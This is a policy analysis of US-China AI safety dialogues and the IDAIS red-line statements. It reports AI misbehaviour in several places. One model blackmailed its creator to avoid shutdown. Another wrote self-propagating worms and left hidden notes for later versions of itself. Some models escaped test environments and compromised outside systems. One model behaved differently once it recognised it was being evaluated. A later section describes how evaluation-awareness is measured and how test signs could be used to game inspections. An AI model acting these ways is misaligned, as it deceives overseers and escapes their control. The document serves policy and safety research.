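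The Safe AI Forum now runs the series with different partners each time: the Berggruen Institute in Venice, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute (which Yao heads) in Shanghai, and Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative in London. The Berggruen Institute also helps fund the Brookings-Tsinghua talks. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*, a grant record, shows $300,000 for IDAIS in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. The Safe AI Forum's *Our mission* gives the organisation's purpose as global coordination that minimises extreme AI risks, so people who think those risks are imaginary are unlikely to take part.

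The group extends beyond the United States and China, and its American part is surprisingly small. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists the signatories of the first four statements. Of the 24 who signed in Beijing, 13 were from China and only three held posts at American universities. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the best-known Western names, are based in Canada. Others came from Britain and Singapore.

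A few signatories hold public posts. Ong Chen Hui, of Singapore's media and technology authority, signed in Venice, and two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), an institute under China's industry ministry, signed in Shanghai. Their signatures bring IDAIS somewhat closer to Track 1.5, though no serving American official appears on the lists. A signature also doesn't prove that someone attended in person. Hinton signed the Beijing statement in 2024, but Concordia AI's *Special Edition* describes July 2025 as apparently his first visit to China.

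### Ditchley Park: registration and an off switch

The first statement came out on October 31, 2023, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit. Its 19 signatories, four of them at Chinese institutions, saw "a serious risk that future AI systems may escape human control altogether." They wanted governments to monitor large data centres, track AI incidents, require outside audits of frontier developers, and make registration mandatory for every model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies. They called on leading companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

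They also proposed red lines. If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut it down at once, along with all its copies. The more basic gap in the text is that it doesn't name any red lines. The shutdown rule would also work only if somebody knew where the copies were. Once a company has released a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone may have saved them, and a government can't shut down copies on strangers' computers. The London signatories conceded in 2026 that such releases are irreversible.

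### Five red lines from Beijing

Five months later, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) supplied five red lines, each a sentence or two long. The signatories promised to extend the list at later meetings.

The first is that no AI should be able to copy or improve itself unless people have expressly approved the step and are helping with it. This includes building a new system at least as able as itself. Copying is fairly easy to test. An evaluator can put a model on a sealed network with its own weights and a spare computer, and see whether it starts a second copy. In ordinary use, large unexplained transfers of data or unexplained computing bills would be warning signs. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Artificial intelligence is facing a crisis of control* quotes Apollo Research, which tests models, on an Anthropic model that tried to write self-propagating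 worms and left hidden notes for later versions of itself.

It is less clear how the rule applies to self-improvement, because companies want AI to help write the code for the next model. If an engineer tells an agent to improve its own training and leaves it running overnight, the agent has human approval but perhaps no human assistance. Read strictly, the rule forbids any system that can do this alone. To enforce it, inspectors would need the company's records of its training runs and of who approved each step.

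The second line, on power-seeking, is that no system should act "to unduly increase its power and influence." This would cover a system that gives itself extra permissions, hoards money or computing capacity, or puts pressure on the people who could switch it off. The Council on Foreign Relations describes a safety test in which a model, told it faced shutdown, tried to blackmail its creator over an affair. Whoever judges a breach can use logs to see what a system did, but must also know what its owner authorised to decide whether the action was undue. An agent that manages investments, for example, is supposed to accumulate money.

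The statement's third item is that no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions. This is a misuse risk rather than a loss of control. To comply, developers would have to remove the dangerous knowledge from a model, block requests for it, or withhold the model. Evaluators can measure how much a model helps, which specialists call uplift, by giving the same task to one group with the model and another with only the internet. But nobody can responsibly run such a test through to a working weapon, so evaluators have to use harmless substitutes or test single steps. The statement also gives no figure for "substantially."

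The fourth line forbids systems that can autonomously carry out cyberattacks causing serious financial losses or equivalent harm. This covers a model that can break into a company, move through its network and lock its files without human direction, but not one that only helps a criminal write a piece of malicious code. Evaluators can test for this ability by building an imitation company network and seeing how far a model gets. By October 2026 there was also evidence from real networks. Several organisations had disclosed that their models got out of weak test environments and compromised outside systems, which led 420 scientists to sign *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026).

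The last line, on deception, protects the other four by requiring that no system be able to make its designers or regulators consistently misunderstand how likely or able it is to cross them. A model that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over. Chicago Policy Review's *AI mishaps are warning signs we can't ignore* (2026) describes how this affected the testing of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model that was good at telling tests from real use. One outside evaluator doubted that it could learn much about the model's alignment (whether its aims match its developers'). Evaluators can compare how a model behaves when it seems to suspect a test and when it doesn't, or examine its internal workings, but they would still believe a system was safe if it consistently broke this rule.

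Three of the five lines (replication, cyberattack and deception) forbid an ability, whether or not the system ever uses it. A model that could copy itself but never has would already be in violation. This strict standard makes testing easier, because one success in the laboratory is enough to show a violation, whereas no number of tests can prove that a system will never misbehave. But it also rules out skills with ordinary uses, since a program that is good at automated security testing is much the same as one that is good at breaking into systems.

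To enforce the red lines, the signatories wanted each country to register large models and training runs and adopt globally aligned rules. Access to world markets would depend on an international audit of those rules. Developers would have to use thorough testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof to show that their systems would not cross the lines. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who took part, told Silicon UK that there was "remarkable agreement" on safety and the red lines.

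### Venice: preparing, assuring, verifying

In Venice, the signatories turned to the institutions needed for such rules. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) makes three proposals and states that the science needed to control very advanced AI does not yet exist.

Emergency preparedness comes first. Each state would set up an authority to detect and respond to AI incidents on its territory. These authorities would meet in a new international body and agree on model registration, incident reporting, contingency plans and "tripwires," presumably signs of danger that trigger a response agreed in advance. The signatories wanted this done however far off advanced AI might be, which was sensible because people who disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive can still agree to have a plan.

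The safety assurance proposal would make the Beijing red lines workable by adding early-warning thresholds, levels of capability that suggest a model is getting close to a line. A model below the thresholds would need only limited testing. If a model exceeded them, its developer would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Engineers in other safety-critical industries already write safety cases. States could require independent experts to approve the case before the developer trained the model further or released it. Monitoring would continue after release, with automatic checks that shut the model down if it operated outside the conditions assumed in the safety case.

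The scheme is reasonable but has a central gap. Aircraft engineers can calculate when a wing will crack, but nobody has a comparable theory of when a language model will deceive its users. The signatories themselves say that testing gives only a coarse understanding of a model. Applied literally in 2024, the rule would probably have stopped the release of any model above the thresholds, which some signatories may well have wanted.

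The third proposal, verification, addresses distrust between states. If China and the United States both promised to declare every very large training run, each would suspect the other of hiding some, but neither would let foreign inspectors copy its best models. The signatories therefore called for research into methods that check a claim without exposing the secrets behind it. They mentioned independent audits, software that logs what a developer did, and mechanisms built into AI chips. A chip might, for example, record how much computing it had done, and inspectors could compare that record with the declared runs.

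The scheme's use of chips also ties it to the dispute over export controls. China has relied heavily on American-designed chips, and Beijing would have good reason to suspect a monitoring device inside them. The signatories asked states to cooperate on safety separately from their competition over capabilities, but that separation looks very difficult for chips.

### Shanghai and London: from the future to the present

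The first three statements had treated loss of control mainly as a future danger. In July 2025 the Shanghai signatories wrote that some systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts." Concordia AI, whose chief executive, Brian Tse, signed the statement, noted the greater urgency but found much of the rest familiar. The signatories again asked for safety assurance from developers and for red lines, and added a call for research into systems that are safe by design rather than made safe afterwards.

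The red lines had changed, however. The earlier list from Beijing mostly forbade abilities, while IDAIS describes the new red lines as actions that AI must never take and says they should be globally verifiable. The signatories may have thought behaviour was easier to observe than abilities. The old standard may also have become awkward as models kept acquiring abilities close to those on the list.

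The statement from the London meeting suggests the second explanation. The participants met at the Royal Society in April 2026 and wrote mainly about terrorists and criminals using AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons. Tsinghua AIR's report on the meeting, *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), includes the full statement. The signatories write that frontier systems can find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser, and that some can carry out attacks that once took specialists weeks. They also cite controlled studies in which models helped people with virology protocols substantially more than the internet alone did.

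Set beside the Beijing list, these findings suggest that AI had reached or come very close to the line on cyberattack, and was approaching the one on weapons. The London signatories don't say so. The phrase "red line" does not appear in their statement at all. They ask instead for capability thresholds that would trigger testing and delay a release, fixed by a legal compact and not only by voluntary promises. They also want:

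- early access to new models for people who defend networks, so that they can repair flaws before attackers find them;
- shared warnings about AI-enabled cyber threats, including between the leading AI countries;
- mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids;
- removal of the most dangerous biological knowledge from the training data of open-weight models.

This is the most practical of the five texts and the only one with a forecast that readers can soon check. It predicts that by about April 2027, people with very few resources will have some of the cyberattack capabilities of states. It also singles out the United States and China as having a particular responsibility to coordinate. Loss of control, the subject that brought the group together, comes up only near the end, as one of the further risks that cyberattacks should warn of. The Brookings-Tsinghua teams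 had also shifted towards non-state actors two months earlier, probably for much the same reasons.

### How far the consensus reaches

The scientists did agree, but they had all chosen to come, so Ord's "remarkable agreement" is less surprising than it sounds. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton and has long dismissed fears of AI escaping control, is not on any of the four published lists. The statements do show that worry about loss of control is not confined to the West. Yao and Zhang helped start the series, and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua dean and governance scholar, signed three of the first four statements.

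Chinese experts outside the group also took the risk seriously in 2026, though usually as one item among several. In views Concordia AI collected around the May summit, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua listed loss of control over AI agents among the cross-border risks the two countries should assess. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also wanted cooperation on loss of control, but said China would not accept being brought into frameworks the United States had defined alone. An international audit with the power to close markets, as in the Beijing text, would face that objection unless China helped write the rules.

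In June 2026 Fudan published *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (Yang, 2026), a report on the risks of artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. Its opening pages list people from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the China Electronics Standardization Institute. Superintelligence was evidently a respectable subject by then, even for people close to standard-setting, though the disagreement between state-affiliated think tanks shows that not everyone considers it urgent.

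The signatories have much less power over companies than their fame suggests. Nobody from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, DeepSeek or Alibaba signed the statements from the first four meetings. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, signed twice, and Dan Hendrycks, who also advised xAI, signed in Shanghai as head of a non-profit. The signatories from Chinese companies were more senior. The founder of Zhipu AI, the head of research at ByteDance and the chief executive of RealAI all signed in Beijing. But their signatures didn't commit their companies to registration, outside audits or spending a third of the research budget on safety.

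Governments also have different priorities. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes consultations that drew more than 1,500 written submissions before one of the 2026 meetings. Most groups put safety first, and only governments put capacity-building first, which means helping countries develop and use AI.

The texts are easier to sign because they leave so much open. The red lines depend largely on inexact words such as "unduly," "substantially" and "consistently." The signatories don't say how much computing or capability would trigger registration, who would staff the international body, or what would happen if the United States or China were the country in breach. Futurism complained that the Venice statement was vague about the risks, which is a little unfair because the statement refers back to the Beijing list. But even with both documents, a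 regulator would still have to work out most of the details.

### Traces in later documents

The scientists had access to Chinese officials. After drafting the Beijing statement, they presented it to senior officials and chief executives. The organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, says the officials "expressed enthusiasm" but doesn't name them. In Shanghai they again presented their text to senior officials. During the Shanghai meeting, Hinton also saw Chen Jining, the city's Party secretary and a member of the Politburo, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025). The official accounts don't say which risks they discussed. No comparable meeting with named American officials is on record.

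Broad calls for control over AI don't show that the dialogues had an effect, because China's Global AI Governance Initiative had already made controllability an aim in October 2023, before the first IDAIS statement. Xi Jinping made one such call at the World AI Conference in July 2026, saying that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control," according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), which MIRI, an American research institute, compiled to show that China is willing to cooperate. The conference's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) also calls for AI to remain always under human control.

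The Venice signatories and China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 both use the term "public good", but they apply it to different things. The signatories called AI safety a global public good, meaning that every country benefits when one prevents a disaster. The Action Plan says that AI itself can be an international public good, which is an argument for sharing the technology. Some of the plan's safety proposals, such as emergency response and mutually recognised testing, resemble the Venice ones, but officials in any regulated industry might suggest them.

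The clearest resemblance to the IDAIS statements is in a risk management framework for developers that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI released in July 2025, with red lines and early-warning indicators. It covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, self-replication, uncontrolled AI research and strategic deception, which include four of the Beijing statement's five subjects, and it adds manipulation and collusion between systems. The laboratory tested 18 leading models against the framework. Researchers from the laboratory also signed the Venice statement. But its director, Zhou Bowen, had proposed yellow and red lines in July 2024, two months before Venice, and Concordia AI notes that the framework resembles those of developers elsewhere. IDAIS probably helped make the idea familiar in Shanghai, but it was not the only possible source.

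The scientists seem to have had less influence on Chinese companies' joint commitments. CAICT published a revised set on July 26, 2025, the day after the Shanghai dialogue ended, and Secrss, a Chinese security news site, reproduced the text. The 22 companies promise to prevent risks "in frontier fields" and to take part in international exchanges, but they don't define those risks or accept any red lines. Two CAICT staff had just signed the scientists' much tougher statement, so CAICT would have known about the stronger wording.

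International reports are harder to use as evidence, because the same people write them. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Kwok-Yan Lam, who signed in Beijing and Venice, heads Singapore's AI safety institute. Both *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) and the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) have sections on assessing loss-of-control risk. In May 2024 Bengio, Hinton, Yao, Zhang and Xue also co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), a paper in Science that warned of an irreversible loss of human control. An official could have picked up the idea from any of these texts without ever seeing an IDAIS statement. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations cited the International AI Safety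 Report when it wrote about AI risk in May 2026.

Chinese leaders also have other advisers. Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, but what he said is not public. Three months later he warned the World AI Conference that AI in charge of its own training could exceed human control, a concern close to the first of the Beijing red lines. He had not spoken publicly about such risks before, and he is not on any of the four published lists of signatories.

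## Meetings between AI companies and safety researchers, and the choice of topics

The companies that build the most advanced American models are almost absent from the scientists' statements, but some had met Chinese experts before the first one came out. In July and October 2023, scientists and policy experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere held private talks in Geneva with people from Tsinghua University and other Chinese state institutions. The Financial Times revealed the meetings in January 2024. Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'*, which relays the story, names the organiser as the Shaikh Group, which mediates in conflict regions such as the Middle East.

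According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*, the participants discussed the risks of AI and how to encourage investment in safety research. Their long-term aim was to find a scientific way to develop more advanced AI safely. One source told the Financial Times that nobody could set international standards for safety and alignment without this group's agreement, and that if the group agreed, others would follow more easily.

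That was ambitious for a group without China's largest developers, since ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not attend. According to DailyAI, Google DeepMind received a briefing but did not attend either. A Tsinghua professor can advise a ministry but can't change how ByteDance tests its models. The organisers may have thought state institutions were a better way to reach Chinese officials, or found it easier to get them to attend.

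A negotiator who was present said the organisers had briefed White House, British and Chinese officials before the talks. None of the published accounts mentions serving officials attending or a joint text. The accounts all depend on one newspaper and its mostly unnamed sources, so they are better evidence of who met than of what anyone agreed.

### Singapore, Shanghai and Beijing

By 2026 Chinese researchers had more technical work to bring to such meetings. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, points to the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests for extreme risks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the results were similar to his company's. The laboratory had written its risk framework with Concordia AI, so the Chinese side also had a published method to compare. Singer is not neutral, since he convenes Track II dialogues between American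 and Chinese AI experts alongside his work at the Carnegie Endowment. Still, Clark's comparison is a good sign that the two sides could now discuss actual tests.

At a Carnegie meeting in Singapore in April 2026, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic staff for access to Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company had not released it to the public. Anthropic refused. Telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, which relays a New York Times report, describes alarm at the White House National Security Council. American officials thought Beijing had almost certainly approved the request.

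The think tank could plausibly have asked for defensive reasons. Anthropic was letting selected organisations use Mythos to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems, and MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) note in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that none was Chinese. A Chinese bank would also want to repair its software. But a model that finds flaws for a bank can also find them for an intelligence service, and Anthropic had no obvious way to limit the think tank to defensive use.

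Other visits and meetings in 2026 were less contentious. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* describes an unofficial expert trip to China just before the May summit, where the shared focus was loss of control. One member contributed a philosophical framework drawing on Western and Confucian thought, so the conversations probably went well beyond engineering.

The Shanghai and Beijing talks that Samm Sacks joined that summer are harder to classify, because she named no organiser and did not say whether anyone exchanged technical methods. She told NPR that the talks were "very substantive" and that she heard a sense of "shared vulnerability and shared precarity created by AI." Her account suggests that the Chinese participants saw AI risk as a common problem, which makes a technical exchange more likely to be worthwhile.

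### Safety knowledge that makes models stronger

Technical talks carry the greatest risk that a safety technique will also strengthen a rival. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to give answers they rate highly. This makes the model safer, but also better at following anyone's instructions. Even research into how models work internally, which many people do for safety reasons, seems to have helped developers build models that can take in more text at once.

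In their May 2024 brief for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Guest and Williams judge topics by two dangers they see in dialogues. The first is **proliferation**, which means helping a rival build stronger systems. An engineer risks this by explaining a training method. The second is **unintended capabilities disclosure**, which means accidentally revealing how strong one's own country's systems are. An engineer could do this just by mentioning that a training method stopped working on the company's newest model, without explaining the method.

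Participants may disclose such things deliberately, to build trust, or accidentally, while discussing something else. Guest and Williams write that a rival could then look for ways around a known strength, attack a known weakness, or act more boldly once it knew what the other side could do.

It is less clear whether disclosure would also speed up an AI race. Guest and Williams cite two formal models with conflicting results. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, more information about rivals makes the race more dangerous. In Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's model, it does so only if a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. Disclosure could also calm a government that had overestimated its rival, or alarm one that had underestimated it. Guest and Williams therefore base their case for caution mainly on national security, which seems right.

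One side may join talks to learn things the other does not want to disclose. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports former officials' view that AI safety talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can also read this published view. Retired general Jack Shanahan told NPR that he had recently begun to hear Chinese participants admit they were "not at parity" in some areas. That admission disclosed little that was secret, but a more specific one might have disclosed more.

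The proliferation argument has weakened somewhat for ordinary techniques. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models were about 3 percent behind American ones on benchmark scores, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. Chinese developers can learn about techniques such as human feedback without a Track II meeting. The concern remains serious for unpublished methods and unreleased models. Shortly before the September 2026 summit, the Trump administration accused Chinese companies of copying American models by "distilling" them, which means training one model on another's answers. An American company whose models might be copied this way has good commercial and security reasons to say little.

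### Sorting topics by what they might reveal

Guest and Williams go through seven themes, looking for topics that are useful but unlikely to cause either kind of leak.

| Theme | Suitable for a dialogue | Riskier |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' practices | Lessons from risk assessments, outside audits and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) | Audit details that expose a model's design or training data |
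| National rules | Whether to have one AI regulator or several | Which risks are most urgent, if the answer depends on unreleased models |
| International rules | Red lines and new institutions | Unpublished evidence about which dangerous abilities will come next |
| Spread to third countries | What researchers should publish | How a company protects its model weights |
| Accidents and misuse | Published research on how they could happen | Problems seen only in unreleased systems |
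| Safety methods | Methods that add little to a model's usefulness | Better ways of using human feedback in training |
| Testing | How much access auditors need, and tests for evading human oversight | Tests for hacking or weapons abilities |

They name three safety methods that should add little to a rival's strength. Multi-agent safety deals with how systems owned by different people interact, as trading programs did in the "flash crash" of 2010. Neither country can solve this problem alone if its systems interact with the other's. Power aversion discourages a system from gathering money or influence that its task doesn't require, which may make the system less useful to an ambitious government. Anomaly detection raises an alarm when a system receives strange inputs or behaves strangely.

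The brief usefully distinguishes tests for offensive abilities, such as knowledge of biological weapons, from tests for evasive abilities, such as a model's capacity to copy itself to a server its developer doesn't control. To find out what a model can do, testers often try hard to bring the ability out, so teaching a rival to test for weapons knowledge may also teach it to extract that knowledge. It is harder to see how a government would use a model that escapes all human oversight against another country, since the model would have escaped that government's oversight too.

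Sharing filters that block harmful requests could carry risks because, as Guest and Williams point out, the United States and China disagree about what is harmful. Chinese rules require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values," and a filter that blocks questions about nerve gas might block questions about politics if it were trained on different examples.

For most topics on the list, whether a discussion is sensitive depends mainly on whether participants use non-public information. Even people who stick to public information can reveal something by what they emphasize. If the Americans suddenly talk about nothing but biological weapons, the Chinese participants may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that an American laboratory has seen something worrying. News that a company has begun red teaming for a particular ability could have the same effect.

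Guest and Williams acknowledge that the rule has a drawback. Participants who keep to published research can still correct misunderstandings and learn how others implement a practice, but much of the best evidence about dangerous abilities comes from unreleased models. This problem has grown since 2024. The experts in Singapore could discuss what Anthropic had published about Mythos, but the model that had made the subject urgent wasn't available for the Chinese participants to examine.

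MacCarthy and Schonander are more permissive, though they are writing about official exchanges. They would have each side share the tools it has developed for a short list of technical risks. The list includes alignment, which they describe partly as getting models to do what users intend. Guest and Williams would worry about sharing methods of that kind. MacCarthy and Schonander don't address this difficulty, but they do rule out export controls and access to American models as topics.

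### Sorting topics by common ground

A topic that reveals nothing sensitive may still be useless if the two sides don't understand the problem in the same way. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for common ground by comparing what governments and companies in the two countries had written for domestic audiences. An Oxford version is titled *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*.

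They collected 44 documents in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including laws and draft laws, technical standards, company white papers and the papers that accompany new models. Most dated from 2023 or later. To avoid language written to please foreigners, they left out local rules, think tank reports and international declarations. Researchers read the documents line by line in the original languages and marked 430 passages, 241 of them Chinese. They labelled each passage by the risk or the type of governance it concerned, using a classification adapted from one at Georgetown University.

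Two authors then independently judged how far the countries agreed on each subject and settled their disagreements by discussion. "Strong" overlap meant most or all of the material agreed. "Moderate" meant some shared understanding with important differences, and "weak" meant most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or emphases.

| Overlap | Risks | Approaches to governance |
|---|---|---|
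| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; bringing together companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; decisions nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; controls on data and computing power; liability; trial schemes |

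The strongest agreement is on fairly undemanding subjects, such as making AI reliable, which few governments would oppose. The "moderate" results are more informative because the two countries often use the same word for different activities. Both wanted developers to evaluate their models, for example. In the American documents, this meant testing whether a model made it easier to build a biological weapon than the internet already did. In the closest Chinese equivalent, a set of tests from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, hazardous chemicals were a type of forbidden content, in the same category as gambling and pornography.

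A model that refuses to print a recipe for a dangerous chemical passes a content test, but it might still help a determined user by correcting one failed laboratory step after another, without producing a passage that a censor would notice. An American and a Chinese official could therefore agree that both countries test for chemical risks when only one country has tested for this kind of help.

American companies had promised independent testing, whereas an Alibaba white paper treated audits by a neutral third party as an option for firms that couldn't audit themselves. Both countries also had a form of registration, but the Biden administration's 2023 executive order set its threshold by the amount of computing used in training, while China required providers of services that could sway public opinion to file their algorithms.

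Siddiqui and colleagues didn't calculate how often their coders agreed, so the three grades are informed judgements rather than measurements. The Chinese sample included 13 corporate documents and the American one only three. A larger weakness is that the American half relied heavily on Biden's executive order, which Donald Trump has since rescinded. The researchers reasonably expect continuity on standards, export controls and occasional talks with Beijing, but no document from 2024 could show what the second Trump administration thought about registering models. The Chinese half is also dated. In 2024 the researchers found only some evidence of Chinese concern about self-replication and evasion of human control, but a year later the Shanghai AI Laboratory was testing for self-replication.

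The study uses its results to propose topics for different meetings. Official talks would cover tests for dangerous capabilities and ways to keep advanced models from terrorists and criminals. Standards bodies would discuss reliability and other commercial product safety issues. Industry groups would bring Chinese companies into their work on labelling AI-generated content. Track II participants would discuss newer ideas, such as computing thresholds, model registration and the use of AI to make other AI safer. Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* later reused some of the study's topics in a poll of experts.

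The two studies can lead to opposite conclusions about which topics to choose. Guest and Williams favour risk assessment, while Siddiqui and colleagues found only weak overlap on it. But weak overlap may be a reason to talk, because experts who already agree have less to learn from each other. Siddiqui and colleagues concede that common ground doesn't show where dialogue would be most valuable, so their method is better at predicting whether a meeting will be easy than whether it will be useful.

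The studies also come from the same small professional circle. Siddiqui works for the Safe AI Forum, which runs the scientists' dialogues. According to the acknowledgements, he commented on Guest and Williams' brief, and Guest commented on his paper. Their shared assumption that more dialogue is desirable is therefore not independent evidence that it is.

### A worked example: models that notice a test

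At a Brookings event in October 2026, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested technical exchanges on AI systems that may behave differently when they recognise that they are being evaluated. The topic suits both approaches, because each country needs to trust its own tests and the ability to recognise a test helps a system evade evaluation rather than carry out attacks.

Suppose an American and a Chinese laboratory each want to know how much a model's good behaviour depends on noticing that it is being tested. A simple experiment would give the model pairs of tasks with the same job and the same opportunity to break a rule, such as by opening a folder it was told not to open. One version contains obvious signs of a test, such as an invented company with a silly name and files that all date from the same minute, while the other looks like ordinary office work. If the model opened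 the folder in 4 percent of the obvious tests and 15 percent of the realistic ones, the gap of 11 percentage points would be a rough measure of this dependence.

A gap of zero would be harder to interpret. The model might behave equally well in both settings, or it might have recognised the realistic version as a test too. The laboratories would have to find out which, perhaps by examining the model's written reasoning or making the second version more convincing. They might also find that the realistic tasks were harder, and that the model opened the folder because it was confused.

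The laboratories could share the paired design, the number of runs needed for a reliable result, and the mistakes that produce a false one. They could also run the experiment on the same open-weight model. If their results differed, they could look for the fault in their methods without revealing anything about their unreleased systems. This would fit Singer's advice to share how to organise red teams.

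Singer opposes sharing how testers prompt models to disclose sensitive data, or specialist knowledge in fields such as biology. For that reason, the forbidden folder is a useful stand-in for a more realistic temptation, such as a chance to break into a power company's network. A researcher might prefer the realistic version, but its test materials could help someone build a better hacking system.

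The laboratories would also need to be careful about discussing methods for bringing out a model's full abilities. Testers may retrain a model, or write software that lets it work alone for long periods, because they could otherwise miss a dangerous ability. Guest and Williams note that this knowledge can help anyone who wants to build a more capable AI agent. They cite as an example the tests that METR, an American evaluation group, uses to check whether a system can replicate itself.

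Even a single number from tests of an unreleased model would be sensitive, because it could show that the developer had a system able to detect quite subtle signs of testing. Some advice about running these tests makes sense only to someone who already has such a system. Raising the general subject now reveals little, since the case of Claude Opus 4.6 is public.

It is harder to decide whether laboratories should share the list of signs that models use to recognise a test. Testers need the list to make their tasks convincing, but a developer could also use it to train a model to behave well whenever those signs appear, so that the model passes a foreign inspection without being any safer. The laboratories could reasonably exchange broad categories of signs, such as odd names and unnatural dates, and keep the test tasks to themselves.

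## The digital economy dialogue and its signed recommendations

The Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy began with commerce and came to AI risk gradually. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (NCUSCR) set it up in 2019 with the Guanchao Cyber Forum, part of a Chinese internet security conference. According to NCUSCR, ten Americans and ten Chinese met that March at the Cosmos Club in Washington to discuss data rules, supply chains and the security of everyday internet-connected devices. NCUSCR's text from that meeting mentions AI only in passing. By November 2021 the group had moved on to chips and business software, but NCUSCR had still published nothing from it on AI risk.

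After each round, both delegations put their names to one set of recommendations for their governments. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams have not done this with any of their main texts. The recommendations are "signed" only in the sense that the published versions list the delegates, since they show no signatures.

### The two delegations

Dennis Blair, a retired admiral, leads the American side. He commanded US forces in the Pacific and was later President Obama's first director of national intelligence, according to NCUSCR (2024). Xu Lin, who used to work at China's economic planning agency, leads the Chinese side. Xu chairs the China-U.S. Green Fund, the National Committee's partner since 2022.

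NCUSCR describes the participants as evenly divided between the two countries, but the host often brings more people. The Chinese outnumbered the Americans by 13 to 7 in Suzhou in December 2023 and by 16 to 8 in Beijing in October 2025. In Washington in October 2024, there were 11 Americans and 10 Chinese. One of the ten, You Jing, ran the foreign exchange office of Beijing's municipal bureau of economy and information technology. If she still held that post at the time, the Washington round was strictly speaking Track 1.5.

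Five of the eight Americans in Beijing had also attended the first meeting in 2019. Liang Zheng and Xiao Qian, AI governance specialists from Tsinghua University, joined the Chinese team in 2025. Xiao also takes part in the Brookings-Tsinghua talks, and her arrival may help explain why loss of control entered the recommendations that year.

No one from a leading AI developer was in either delegation in the last three rounds. Alibaba had sent someone in 2019 and ByteDance in 2021, but the companies that build AI models stopped taking part just as the group began to write about the models. The business members in Beijing came from insurance, private equity, consulting and the chip industry.

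### How they reach a text

NCUSCR says the two sides write the agreement at the end of each dialogue, and the organisers then send it to relevant offices in both governments. It doesn't say who drafts the text or whether one delegate can block a sentence. The Beijing agreement mentions a TikTok deal that came after the meeting, so the drafting continues afterwards. The posted versions date from about four to six months after the rounds they describe, though officials may receive theirs sooner.

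When the delegates disagree, they can attribute a view to one team. The 2021 text has two lists of complaints, six from the Chinese and six from the Americans. In the National Committee's Suzhou agreement, only the American team asks China to stop preventing foreign businesspeople from leaving the country. The Chinese delegates could sign the document without endorsing that request.

"Agreement" is also too strong a word for what the delegates produce. The Chinese title of the 2025 text means "consensus memorandum," and the organisers used the same name in English for the second round, in NCUSCR's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Memorandum*. In March 2019 the participants called their text a "joint accounting" of what they discussed.

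### What the delegates recommended in Beijing

The eighth round ran from October 28 to 31, 2025, and overlapped with a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi in South Korea. Tsinghua University's Institute for Carbon Neutrality separately recorded a visit by Blair and four of his colleagues on the last day. The table lists the main recommendations on AI, semiconductors and official talks in the National Committee's Beijing agreement.

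| Subject | Recommendation | Addressed to |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Agree not to carry out cyberattacks on each other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure | Both governments |
| AI | Start talks on AI safety and security, focused on compatible testing methods | Both governments |
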